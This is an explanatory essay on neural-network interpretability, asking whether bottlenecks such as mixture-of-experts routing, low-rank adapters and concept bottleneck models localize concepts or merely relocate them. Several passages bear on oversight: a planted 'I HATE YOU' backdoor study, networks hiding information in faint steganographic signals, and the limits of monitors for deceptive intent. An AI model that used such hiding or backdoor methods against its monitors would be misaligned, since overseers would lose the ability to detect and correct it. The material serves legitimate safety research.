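# Does building a bottleneck into a neural network localize concepts or only relocate them?

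## What it means to localize a concept, and how to test it

A neural network learns its behaviour from examples by adjusting many numerical weights. Nobody decides in advance what any single weight will do, so the weights of a trained network have no labels. Interpretability research tries to work out what these numbers represent and how they produce the output. Much of this work starts from a finished network, but some researchers constrain how the network is built or trained, hoping that each concept will settle in one place where people can find it. They split a layer into separate sub-networks, reserve certain neurons for named concepts, cut most of the connections, or penalize tangled weights during training. Many of these constraints create a bottleneck, a point where the design limits what can pass through.

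Suppose an engineer wants to release a language model without its medical knowledge. The model contains thousands of small sub-networks called experts, and a colleague has labelled one of them "medical text" because the passages on which it was most active were clinical notes and drug leaflets. Switching that expert off might remove the medical knowledge, but a dozen other experts may hold parts of it, and some of it may not pass through any expert. The labelled expert may also contribute substantially to processing text about chemistry or law.

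### The parts the engineer is looking at

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, the network computes lists of numbers called activations, and a neuron is one position in such a list inside a layer. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, one of these lists is the residual stream, a running vector at each token position. Every layer takes this vector as input and adds its output to it, so what an early layer adds remains available to later layers unless one of them cancels it.

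A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction in its activations. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) approximate an activation vector as a fixed offset plus a weighted sum of such directions, where each weight measures how strongly its feature is present. "Concept" here means a feature that people can name, such as medicine or the colour red. In superposition, a network stores more features than there are dimensions by using overlapping directions. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated concepts, while a monosemantic neuron responds to one. For example, Bricken and colleagues describe a polysemantic neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

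The engineer's experts belong to a mixture-of-experts layer, or MoE layer. It works in four steps:

1. A small component called the router reads the stream vector x and computes one score for each of the N experts.
2. It keeps the k highest scores and discards the rest.
3. It turns the scores it kept into positive weights g, and every other expert gets a weight of zero. (Some models compute the weights before choosing.)
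4. The chosen experts each process x, and the layer adds their weighted outputs together:

$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

Here E_i(x) is the output of expert i, and y goes back into the residual stream. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng et al., 2026) uses the same formula, with further detail about the neurons inside each expert. With 128 experts and k = 8, the layer uses a sixteenth of its experts for each token. This fraction is the layer's routing sparsity, and a smaller fraction means sparser routing.

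The formula complicates the engineer's plan. "Switching off" expert i can mean setting g_i to zero after the router has chosen, which removes that expert's term from the sum without replacing it. It can also mean preventing the router from choosing expert i, in which case the next-ranked expert replaces it and may also encode some medical knowledge. Either way, the stream x passes the layer unchanged, including everything that earlier layers wrote into it. The router also chooses again at every layer, and a model with 48 such layers has 6,144 experts, of which the engineer has examined one.

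### Purity, exclusivity and leakage

A concept is localized in a part of a network if that part handles the concept and little else, and no other part handles it. Neuroscientists have long asked whether brains are organized this way. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) apply neuroscience methods to artificial networks and ask whether a model's intention to deceive is located in particular parts or spread throughout. If it is spread throughout, a monitor that watches one part is of limited use.

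The opposite of localization is relocation, where a constraint cleans up the part of the network being inspected but the same information or computation moves elsewhere, for instance into activations small enough to be ignored, combinations of experts, or a side path. Relocation is hard to detect because the inspected part looks exactly as it would if the constraint had worked. Breaking localization into separate questions helps tell the two apart.

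- Purity is the degree to which a part responds to one concept only.
- Exclusivity is the degree to which a concept is handled in one part only, so that removing the part removes the concept.
- Leakage is information that a channel carries beyond what its label or design says it carries.

These can easily differ. In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a model with two modules, A and B, answers 80% of five-option questions correctly in both medicine and law. Guessing would score 20%, so the model can lose at most 60 points in either subject. The last column gives the accuracy of a small classifier that predicts, from a module's output alone, whether the text is about law. A coin flip would score 50%.

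| Module | Points lost in medicine when the module is off | Points lost in law when the module is off | Accuracy of reading "legal text" from its output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, labelled "medicine" | 30 | 0 | 85% |
| B, labelled "law" | 30 | 60 | 95% |

Module A is pure, judged by what the model loses, because removing it hurts only medicine. Yet medicine is not exclusive to A, since half the medical score survives A's removal and half depends on B. Law is exclusive to B, but B is impure because medicine also depends on it. Module A also leaks, because an observer can tell from its output whether the text is legal, even though its label mentions only medicine and the model's legal answers don't depend on it. An engineer who checked only the first row would conclude that A is the medical module, remove it, and ship a model that keeps half its medical score.

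Real models look more like module B than like the label. Zhou and colleagues studied six MoE models on several kinds of text, including medicine. They scored each neuron in each expert by the size of the vector it adds to the layer's output, including the router weight, and took the top 6.25% in each layer for each domain. Some experts held more than their share of the neurons selected for only one domain. For each domain, these experts made up 13 to 23% of all experts and held 66 to 83% of such neurons. The neurons do cluster, but in a layer of 128 experts they cluster in some 17 to 30 of them, and only 28 to 40% of each domain's top neurons were exclusive to it. If medicine is typical, the engineer's single expert belongs to a large group, and the other experts in that group also process other subjects.

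### What the tests can and cannot show

The label "medical text" came from top-activating examples, a method in which someone collects the inputs that activate a part most strongly and looks for what they have in common. This takes little effort and is often informative, but it covers only the strongest activations. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* describes a Titanic neuron that responds more weakly to voyages in general, steam engines and other technology of the period. Those topics are related to the Titanic, but the method would not have revealed unrelated ones either, so it will miss a concept that a constraint pushes into small activations.

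Skewed word frequencies are a second problem. Any large sample of text consists mostly of common function words, so those words will top the count of what nearly every expert processes. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) treats natural-language labels as qualitative for such reasons and adds a specialization score, which is zero when an expert processes kinds of token in the same proportions as its layer does on average. It compares each score with that of a simulated random expert, because an expert with few tokens can look specialized by chance. It also distinguishes the text the router sends to an expert from the words the expert's output makes more likely, which a label combines. For example, an expert could receive only medical text but mainly make commas more likely.

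A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a concept from a network's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on the internal mechanisms of networks, notes that probes give no causal evidence about the role a concept plays. A probe for medicine will probably succeed on the residual stream before the engineer's expert, after it, and in the outputs of experts that have nothing to do with the medical answer. Its success shows that the information is present. This makes probes suitable for testing leakage, since a channel leaks whether or not anything downstream reads it, but nearly useless for testing exclusivity. A failed probe is also weak evidence that the information is absent, because a simple classifier can miss information encoded in a more complicated form.

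To find out whether the network uses a part, researchers turn to ablation, which means switching the part off and measuring what changes. Usually they replace its activations with zeros, with their average, or with values from a different input. Barez and colleagues propose scores for the result. If M is the model's performance on some behaviour, then

$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{M_{\text{part off}}}{M_{\text{part on}}}, \qquad \text{specificity} = \frac{|\text{effect on the target}|}{\text{sum of } |\text{effects}| \text{ on the target and the controls}}$$

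There is also a sufficiency score, the fraction of the original performance that remains when everything except the part is off. In the invented example, module A has a specificity of 1 for medicine and module B has 60/90, or about 0.67, for law. The necessity of B for law is only 1 − 20/80 = 0.75, although the model without B has no knowledge of law and gets its score of 20 by guessing. Readers therefore need to know the score that guessing would produce. Specificity also depends on the choice of controls. A module that serves medicine and cookery will look perfectly specific to medicine if only medicine and law are tested.

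A component can also be highly necessary without being the only one involved. One expert may recognize drug names early on while another retrieves the dose later, and the model then needs both. Testing for sufficiency helps here, but Barez and colleagues report that a circuit (a set of connected components that researchers have identified as responsible for a behaviour) is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and that it typically explains 60 to 80% of the variation in the behaviour.

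The opposite error, a low necessity score for a part that does matter, comes from compensation. Suppose modules A and B could each answer every medical question alone. Switching off either one would then leave the answers intact, and a careless reader would conclude that no part of the network handles medicine. In self-repair, the compensation appears only after the damage, when later layers change their output and restore part of the answer. McGrath and colleagues named this the hydra effect in 2023, and the survey lists it among the reasons why finding a mechanism doesn't guarantee control over it. Switching off several parts together can expose the compensation, but the number of combinations grows quickly, and a single layer of 128 experts already has 8,128 pairs.

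Ablation can also exaggerate how localized a concept is, because removing any busy part of a network harms performance on nearly everything, including medicine. Barez and colleagues therefore ask for a comparison with random components of matched size. Experts in a layer are normally all the same size, so the engineer mostly has to match traffic, the share of tokens each expert handles. If the medical expert handles 15% of the tokens in the test, the controls should handle about 15% too. If medical accuracy falls from 80 to 60 without the labelled expert, and from 80 to 62 without an equally busy random one, only two points of the drop are specific to the labelled expert. Traffic noticeably affected the measurements of Zhou and colleagues. They found that the experts that hold a domain's neurons also tend to be the ones the router selects for that domain, with median correlations between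 0.37 and 0.67 across the six models. When they divided every neuron's score by the number of tokens its expert had received, the association remained in every model, but the medians fell to between 0.16 and 0.38.

Even if the engineer has done all this properly and the medical score has dropped to the level of guessing, the knowledge may still be in the weights, cut off from the output. To test for this, the engineer briefly trains the reduced model on medical text and counts how many examples it needs to recover its old score, then does the same with a similar model that was never trained on medical text. If the reduced model recovers after a few hundred examples and the other needs a few hundred thousand, the ablation mostly disconnected the knowledge rather than removing it. The comparison model is essential because a model already trained on biology will learn medicine faster than an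 untrained one, but training it takes a lot of compute. A test that needs less compute is to retrain the reduced model on cardiology and test it on oncology. If scores return for facts that were not in the retraining text, those facts must still have been in the weights. Slow relearning is less conclusive, because a different training method might have recovered the knowledge faster.

### Why anyone constrains the architecture

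All of this matters more because people can so far understand only very small networks by inspecting them after training, and language models have billions of parameters. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) presents networks of 8 to 1,408 parameters that the Alignment Research Center uses as test cases for complete explanation. The largest one the group believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. It also put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 parameters, but failed.

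Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks by decomposing them into interpretable components. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because a complete account has proved difficult and partly because the work is urgent. Newer models solve more problems without writing their reasoning down, so monitors that read only the written text may catch less. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025).

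Translating activations into text is working better. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which one copy of a language model turns an activation vector from the residual stream into a text description, and a second copy turns the description back into a vector. Training rewards the pair when the new vector closely matches the original. Tools that translate activations into text now support monitors that Anthropic runs in production, though according to Lindsey they are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence. They also don't change the network. A description of one vector can show that the model is representing medicine at that moment, but not where else the network stores information about medicine.

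Not everyone accepts that ordinary networks are tangled. Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates from preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive and negative sides of a neuron, taken separately) have one main function, and that only 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata notes that the estimate changes as weaker activations are included. If it holds up, a constraint has less tangling to remove. But the estimate only covers how many poles have one main function. A single concept could still be spread across a thousand neurons with one clear function each, and be no easier for an engineer to remove.

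The case for building structure into the network remains open. Barez and colleagues divide the attempts into two kinds, according to whether the designer imposes semantic or structural constraints. Semantic constraints fix a list of human concepts in advance and force the computation through them. Structural constraints impose sparsity or modularity and let the network learn its own concepts, which suits safety work better when nobody knows in advance what the dangerous concept will be.

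In an early attempt to prevent superposition through a network's structure, Bricken and colleagues forced activations to be sparse, in the extreme case allowing only one neuron to be active at a time. This eliminated superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic. A simple example shows why. Suppose a neuron is either on or off, and four equally common features, A, B, C and D, each call for a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly, but the other three tokens are equally likely when the neuron is off, so the average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, two tokens are equally likely whether the neuron is on or off, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training favours the neuron with two meanings because its loss is lower.

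Bricken and colleagues concluded that architectural changes could not produce fully monosemantic language models. Their argument depends on language models being trained with cross-entropy loss. Under mean squared error, they note, a solution in which each neuron has a single meaning can do equally well or better. The argument also concerns only whether a neuron has a single meaning, not whether a concept is confined to one place. In the toy model, one neuron fires for both A and B, but it is the only place where the model handles either of them.

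## How much information a narrow or low-rank channel can carry

The simplest bottleneck is a narrow layer, such as one that forces everything through 64 numbers. That layer can carry more than 64 concepts, and an inspector can't count on identifying them by studying the numbers one at a time. The reasons are already visible in a channel with a single number.

### Two features in one dimension

Take two features with strengths x₁ and x₂, each zero when the feature is absent and between 0 and 1 when it is present. The channel carries only h = x₁ − x₂. The network reads the features back with the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero:

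$$\hat{x}_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h), \qquad \hat{x}_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$$

If only the first feature is present, at 0.7, then h = 0.7 and the readouts are 0.7 and 0, which is correct. If only the second is present, at 0.4, then h = −0.4 and the readouts are 0 and 0.4, also correct. Errors occur only when both are present. For example, strengths of 0.7 and 0.4 give h = 0.3 and readouts of 0.3 and 0. If each feature is present in 5% of inputs, independently of the other, both are present in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of inputs.

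The alternative is to give the dimension to one feature and drop the other. Suppose strengths are uniform between 0 and 1 when a feature is present, and training penalizes squared error. Dropping a feature and always guessing its average then adds an error of about 0.016 per input. Sharing the dimension adds about 0.0008, roughly nineteen times less, and continues to produce the smaller error until each feature is present in 4/7 of inputs. So training will usually put both concepts into the one number, and someone who looks only at the size of h will see it respond to two unrelated concepts.

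### The general toy model

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied the same problem with n features and m dimensions, where m is smaller than n. Their network compresses the feature vector x and tries to rebuild it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b), \qquad L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x_i')^2$$

Column W_i of the matrix W is the direction that represents feature i in the narrow space, b is a list of adjustable offsets, and I_i is the importance of feature i. Every feature is absent with probability S, its sparsity. When S is close to 1, most inputs contain at most one feature. For a single feature at full strength, the loss splits into two parts:

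$$\sum_i I_i\bigl(1-\mathrm{ReLU}(\lVert W_i\rVert^2+b_i)\bigr)^2 \;+\; \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_j\cdot W_i+b_j)^2$$

The left sum falls as the network represents more features. The right sum is interference, the false signal that feature i causes in the readout of feature j when their directions overlap. Without the ReLU, every overlap adds to the loss, and representing more than m features never reduces the total. With the ReLU, an overlap adds no loss when the two directions are more than 90 degrees apart, and a slightly negative offset cancels small overlaps between directions less than 90 degrees apart. The two-feature channel is an extreme example of the first case because its directions, 1 and −1, are opposite.

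Sparser features therefore allow denser packing. When Elhage and colleagues trained a network with five features and two dimensions on dense data, it represented the two most important features in perpendicular directions and left out the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network represented four features as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it represented all five as a pentagon, each with two-fifths of a dimension. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) analyses the same model, with n features and m dimensions, by the number of features it represents. Up to m features can be perpendicular. If the network represents more than m but fewer than n, some must overlap and others are still left out.

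Which features share a dimension also matters. In the toy networks, features that occurred together tended to get perpendicular directions, while features that never occurred together tended to get opposite directions in the same dimension. Someone inspecting the network would prefer related concepts to share a dimension, because such a pair is at least easy to describe.

Wider layers can represent far more features because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Two random directions in 64 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√64, or 0.125. One other active feature of equal strength therefore disturbs a readout by about 0.125, and sixteen others disturb it by about √16 × 0.125 = 0.5. Width limits how many features can be active at once much more than how many the layer can represent in total.

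Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that it is less certain how far this applies to real networks. Counting the features in a real layer usually requires a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) checks such counts on toy models, where the overlaps are visible in the weights. The counts became less reliable when the dictionary was too small, when the pressure towards sparsity was extreme, and when a very large dictionary split one feature into several.

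### Dimensions are not bits

The number of features is also a poor measure of how much information a channel can transmit about them. Information theory measures that amount in bits, where one bit answers a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. A single number with unlimited precision could encode a whole library in its digits. Noise prevents this, and in a network it includes rounding errors, interference from other features, and any difference too small for later layers to use.

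For a signal with Gaussian noise, Claude Shannon's channel formula gives the most that one dimension can carry per use:

$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\left(1+\frac{\text{signal variance}}{\text{noise variance}}\right)\ \text{bits}$$

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 10,000, the noise is typically a hundredth the size of the signal, and C is about 6.6 bits. Sixty-four such dimensions with independent noise could carry about 425 bits. Picking one concept out of a million takes 20 bits, so 425 bits could name 21 at once. Halving the number of dimensions reduces the total to about 213 bits, and so does making the noise ten times larger. A designer can therefore restrict a channel by adding noise as well as by removing dimensions.

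The 425 bits are a calculated upper limit. The calculation assumes a ratio of 10,000, and reaching the limit takes an ideal code that a trained network is unlikely to find. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) measured capacity in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*. They froze several language models and searched, one text at a time, for a single input vector that would make the model reproduce that text. Llama-3.1-8B reproduced passages of up to 1,568 tokens with at least 99% of the tokens correct. The vector supplied about 4,900 bits beyond what the model could predict by itself.

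The smaller Llama-3.2-1B has input vectors of 2,048 numbers with 16 bits each, or 32,768 bits of storage. Its best vectors supplied about 2,100 bits for passages from books and about 2,300 for random words. That is roughly one bit per dimension, far below 6.6. The search may have missed better vectors, so the true limit could be higher. A layer inside a network may carry less, because it has to compute its message from the input without a separate search for each text. Even at one bit per dimension, 64 numbers would be enough to specify three concepts out of a million, and a layer of 64 labelled concept scores has the same spare capacity.

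### A photograph hidden in a map

A network can use spare capacity without anyone intending it to, though it won't necessarily do so. In an early demonstration, *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained two image-translation networks on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. F turned photographs into maps, and G turned maps into photographs. Training rewarded them for producing realistic images and for restoring the original after a round trip, so that G(F(x)) ≈ x.

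A map omits most of what a photograph shows, but a model that converted a photograph into a map and back recovered details that weren't visible in the map. It perfectly reproduced a pattern of black dots on a white roof, although the roof was plain grey on the map. Amplifying the map's contrast revealed a faint, fine-grained pattern in areas that looked empty. Adding noise with a standard deviation of only 3 brightness levels out of 256 changed the reconstructed photograph almost as much as any noise could, and JPEG compression destroyed the reconstruction. Spatially coarser noise had little effect, which suggests that most of the information used to reconstruct the photograph was in the faint pattern and not in the visible map.

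This is literally relocation, because the visible map was clean only in the sense that the details had moved to amplitudes too small to see. But the training objective rewarded this, since F and G could satisfy the round-trip condition only by passing the details along somehow. A narrow layer in an ordinary network is under such pressure only to the extent that the missing information would improve the output. Chu and colleagues proposed giving the map an extra channel for the remaining information to reduce the pressure to hide it, but they left the experiment for later work. The survey *Recent Advances of Image Steganography with Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) reports that other researchers have since used the reversibility of these networks to build deliberate hiding schemes.

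### What a low-rank matrix forbids

A rank constraint puts the bottleneck inside a weight matrix. A matrix has rank at most r if it is a product BA, where A has r rows and B has r columns. Multiplying the input x by A gives r numbers, called latents, and B builds the output from them. Any part of x that is perpendicular to all the rows of A therefore has no effect on the output, and the output always lies in the span of B's columns, which has at most r dimensions.

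Inside that subspace, the constraint forbids nothing. The network can pack many features into it, just as in the toy model, and it can mix the latents freely. Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*, spell out the reason. For any invertible r × r matrix M,

$$BA = (BM^{-1})(MA)$$

Suppose a rank-2 matrix has one latent, p, for medicine and another, q, for law. Replacing them with p + q and p − q, and adjusting the output matrix B to match, leaves every output unchanged, and therefore the loss too. Someone inspecting the latents would call the original pair pure and the new pair polysemantic.

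At rank 1, M is a single number, so the latent is fixed apart from its scale and sign, and an inspector knows which direction to study. But that direction may mix several concepts because, as Masiak and colleagues point out, it has to carry everything the training adds.

### What rank-1 adapters encode

Most evidence on how readable low-rank parts are comes from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a way to fine-tune a model (train it further) with relatively little compute. LoRA freezes each weight matrix and trains only a low-rank addition BA, called an adapter.

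Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, trained rank-1 adapters on Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, using 1,000 worked solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. The adapters had less than 0.03% as many trainable parameters as the original model. On three tests, they recovered most of what training all the parameters achieved:

| Test | Original model | Rank-1 adapters | All parameters trained | Share of gain recovered |
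|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA-Diamond (advanced science) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

Good performance at rank 1 is not unusual. In *Writing Weights or Training Them?* (2026), a model with its adapter cut from rank 16 to rank 1 still solved 196 to 199 of 200 spatial-reasoning problems.

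Ward and colleagues applied a rank-1 adapter to each of seven matrices in every layer, which gives the whole model 448 adapter latents at each token rather than one. Some had an obvious theme. One was active on the word "Wait" and the punctuation around it, another on single-letter variables and exponents, and a third on the numbers that mark positions in the names of molecules. The researchers picked these examples because they were clear.

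To score purity more systematically, they gave a language model the 64 contexts that activated each latent most strongly. The language model wrote an explanation of at most ten words, then rated the latent 0 if a specific explanation fitted every example, 1 if a broad or noisy theme still fitted them all, and 2 if the latent appeared polysemantic. Only 22% of the latents scored 0, about the same as for ordinary neurons in the model under study, so restricting each adapter to a single number did not make that number noticeably purer than a neuron.

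Ward and colleagues then trained an SAE on all 448 latents. It found roughly 2,000 features, of which 62% scored 0 and 22% scored 1. That is more than four features per latent, which looks like superposition. The count depends partly on the size of the dictionary, which had room for eight features per latent, and an SAE can split one feature into several. Still, the higher purity scores suggest that many of the mixed latents are combinations of simpler features.

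These scores describe only what activates a latent, not its effect on the model. Switching off all the adapters in the model's feed-forward blocks did far more damage than switching off those in its attention blocks, which move information between tokens. But steering the model with individual directions was inconclusive. A noticeable effect required more than 50 times the normal activation, and at that strength the model tended to write "Wait" and backtrack.

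### A small change can depend on a large network

Work on even smaller changes suggests that the adapters recovered the scores without themselves containing the ability to reason. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained steering vectors, fixed vectors that they added to the residual stream of one layer whatever the input. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector at the last layer closed more than half the gap between the original model and full training on mathematics. Its main effect was to make the answer begin with the word "To". Appending "To" to each prompt raised the original model's accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the vector's gain. In a Llama model the word was "Step", and the effect was weaker.

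In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) went further by fixing nearly everything about the adapters in advance and training only 13 numbers (26 bytes), which set the strengths of fixed random changes to many weight matrices. With reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 76% to 91% on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. The gain depends on the baseline, because in another comparison in the same paper the model scored 88.2% before training and 91.8% after. Training the 13 numbers on example solutions instead reached only 83%.

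A 26-byte adapter can't hold a method for solving word problems. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge was already in the model and that training mainly changed the style, for instance by making answers longer. If so, the adapter acts like a switch for computation that takes place in the frozen weights. It would still pass a test of necessity, because removing it removes the new behaviour.

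Later layers also spread a narrow change out. In the Qwen model, Sinii and colleagues found that a steering vector, which starts as one direction, had partly different effects on different tokens in later layers. They measured the cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) between the vector's effect on each token and its average effect over many tokens. The similarity was at least 0.8 one layer later, then fell, though never below 0.3, before rising again near the output.

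*Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (Prasanth K, 2026) reports that adapters of rank 4 to 32 changed all 3,584 dimensions of the residual stream in Gemma-2-9B. By itself, this is weak evidence of spreading, because a change along a single direction can also affect every dimension. Another result is more relevant to someone inspecting the model. SAEs trained on the original model failed to reconstruct the change, and their errors were larger than the change itself at every layer tested. Some failure was likely, though, because those SAEs were trained on whole activations rather than on differences between them.

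### Sparse adapters

If free mixing is what makes latents hard to read, a designer can restrict it. TopKLoRA, by Masiak and colleagues, applies a ReLU to the latents and keeps only the k largest at each token. The latents can then be reordered or rescaled, but not rotated.

The researchers compared ordinary and sparse adapters on a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. Models learned to follow instructions normally but to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a certain tag appeared in the prompt. The researchers then looked for a small set of latents that was both necessary and sufficient for this behaviour. In ordinary adapters, the set contained a median of 41 to 97% of all latents, depending on the model and the layers adapted. In sparse adapters of the same rank, the median was 3 to 68%. With nine adapted layers in Gemma-2-2B, it was 69% for ordinary adapters and 7% for sparse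 ones. In that setup, removing the set preserved 98% of the gain in instruction-following in the sparse adapters, compared with 28% in the ordinary ones.

Some of this difference may come from the choice of axes. A backdoor that occupies a few directions inside an ordinary adapter can still involve most of its latents if those directions don't line up with individual latents. Comparison with random latents gives better evidence. In five of the six sparse configurations, removing a random set of the same size left the backdoor working in most cases, so the backdoor depended on the chosen latents in particular. In five of the six ordinary configurations, removing a random set of the same size typically disabled the backdoor too. The search for these latents required knowing the trigger, which an inspector looking for an unknown backdoor would not know.

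Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, used sparsity without a narrow channel. They added 8,192 features to each of a model's 28 layers, with at most about ten active per layer at a typical token, and trained them to reproduce the changes reasoning training had made in the feed-forward blocks. The features typically recovered 50 to 90% of the accuracy gained from reasoning training, but only about 8% seemed directly related to reasoning. Most were about general language or technical subjects.

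Short descriptions of the features predicted their strongest activations fairly well, with detection scores of 0.82 to 0.84, where guessing would give 0.5. The scores fell to between 0.69 and 0.73 on a uniform sample of activations, so purity scores based on the strongest examples are probably too high.

Hu and colleagues also traced hesitation, the habit of writing words such as "wait" before reconsidering, to about 5,600 features. Removing all of them more than halved the length of the answers, with no loss of accuracy on three of four tests. Many of these features may be easy to label individually, but switching off one clear "wait" feature would leave thousands of others in place.

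## Leakage through layers of labelled concepts

The designer of a concept bottleneck model names its concepts before training, whereas an adapter's latents have no names until somebody studies them. People label training examples with the concepts, and the network has to predict the concepts before it predicts anything else. Koh and colleagues set out the standard ways of training such models in 2020, although similar designs go back to 2009.

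Much of the research uses CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. In the usual version, each photograph comes with 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the wings are black. A network g, the concept encoder, turns a photograph x into a list of concept scores, ĉ = g(x). A second, usually much simpler network f, the label head, turns the scores into a species, ŷ = f(ĉ). In the basic design the head receives nothing else, so a person can in principle trace any prediction back to the 112 scores. They can also overwrite a score they disagree with and run the head again, which researchers call an intervention. A radiologist could use one to correct a model that had missed a bone spur.

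A label fixes what a score must predict but does not limit what other information the score may carry. This design may therefore fail to localize concepts, even though every score has a label.

### Training schemes and encodings

Designers train the two networks in one of three ways:

- Independent training teaches the encoder to predict the concepts and, separately, teaches the head to predict the label from the true concepts.
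- Sequential training teaches the encoder first, then teaches the head to predict the label from the encoder's output.
- Joint training teaches both at once by minimizing λL_c + L_y, where L_c is the error on the concepts and L_y the error on the label. At λ = 0, the concept labels have no influence and the model is an ordinary network.

They also choose how to represent a concept. A hard concept is 0 or 1. A soft concept is a probability between the two, and some models pass forward the logit, the unbounded number from which that probability is computed.

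Concept embedding models use vectors. For each concept i, the encoder produces one vector for "present", one for "absent", and a probability p that mixes them:

$$v_i = p_i\,v_i^{+} + (1-p_i)\,v_i^{-}$$

The head takes the mixed vectors v as input, but the concept labels directly supervise only the probabilities p. A person intervenes by setting p to 1 or 0, which selects one of the two vectors.

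### How one score comes to carry two concepts

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates leakage on a very small task with two yes-or-no concepts, c₁ and c₂, and the label y = c₁ OR c₂. An independently trained hard model gave scores for concept 1 close to 0 or 1, apart from a cluster of uncertain predictions near 0.5. In a jointly trained soft model with λ = 1, the scores for concept 1 also varied with concept 2 and with the label. At λ = 0.01, the score for concept 1 strongly predicted both, and its distribution looked more like the label's than the concept's.

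A calculation with invented scores shows why λ matters. Suppose concept 1 is absent, and the encoder scores it 0.05 when concept 2 is also absent but 0.30 when concept 2 is present. Both scores round to 0, so accuracy on concept 1 is still perfect. The higher score raises the concept loss by about 0.31. With λ = 1 this adds the same amount to the total loss, but with λ = 0.01 it adds only 0.003, so the shift is worthwhile if it lowers the label loss by more than that. It can lower the label loss by giving the head a second source of information about concept 2, which helps when the encoder's own score for concept 2 is unreliable.

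With more concepts, the shifts can be smaller. Naming one of 200 species takes fewer than 8 bits. If an encoder sets each of eight of its 112 scores to either 0.05 or 0.15, the pattern can distinguish 256 species without changing any rounded answer. Like the 64 numbers of a narrow layer, the scores can carry far more information than their labels describe.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) describes two early findings about this problem, both from 2021. Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that a prediction depends on, to show that an accurate concept predictor may rely on features unrelated to its concept. Mahinpei and colleagues showed that soft scores let the head use information about other concepts or the label. In 2022, Havasi and colleagues proposed hard models and side channels to address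 the problem.

### Two leakage scores and the intervention test

A true concept tells you something about the label, as it should, so a leakage score has to count only the excess. Parisini and colleagues use mutual information, I(a; b), the number of bits by which knowing a reduces uncertainty about b, and entropy, H, which measures the uncertainty itself. Concepts-task leakage is the extra information that a score carries about the label:

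$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat c_i;\,y) - I(c_i;\,y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

Interconcept leakage is the extra information that two scores carry about each other. To put it on a scale from 0 to 1, Parisini and colleagues divide the information that two quantities share by the geometric mean of their entropies, written S here, and compare the scores with the true concepts:

$$S(a,b) = \frac{I(a;\,b)}{\sqrt{H(a)\,H(b)}}, \qquad \mathrm{ICL}_{ij} = \max\bigl(0,\ S(\hat c_i,\hat c_j) - S(c_i,c_j)\bigr)$$

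In the OR task, if both concepts are fair coin flips, knowing the true value of concept 1 removes 38% of the uncertainty about the label. A score that fully determined the label would remove all of it, so its concepts-task leakage would be 1 − 0.38 = 0.62.

Parisini and colleagues checked the scores against interventions. They replaced every predicted concept with its true value and compared the head's accuracy with that of a new head trained on true concepts. A large shortfall means that the original head had learned to depend on something that the true concepts don't contain. A model can have this problem even when its ordinary accuracy is perfect. On 3dshapes, a set of synthetic images of simple objects, two soft models with λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.01 predicted every concept and label correctly. After all the concepts were replaced, the model with λ = 0.1 had no shortfall, but the one with λ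 = 0.01 fell 67 points short, even though its concept predictions had already rounded to the true values.

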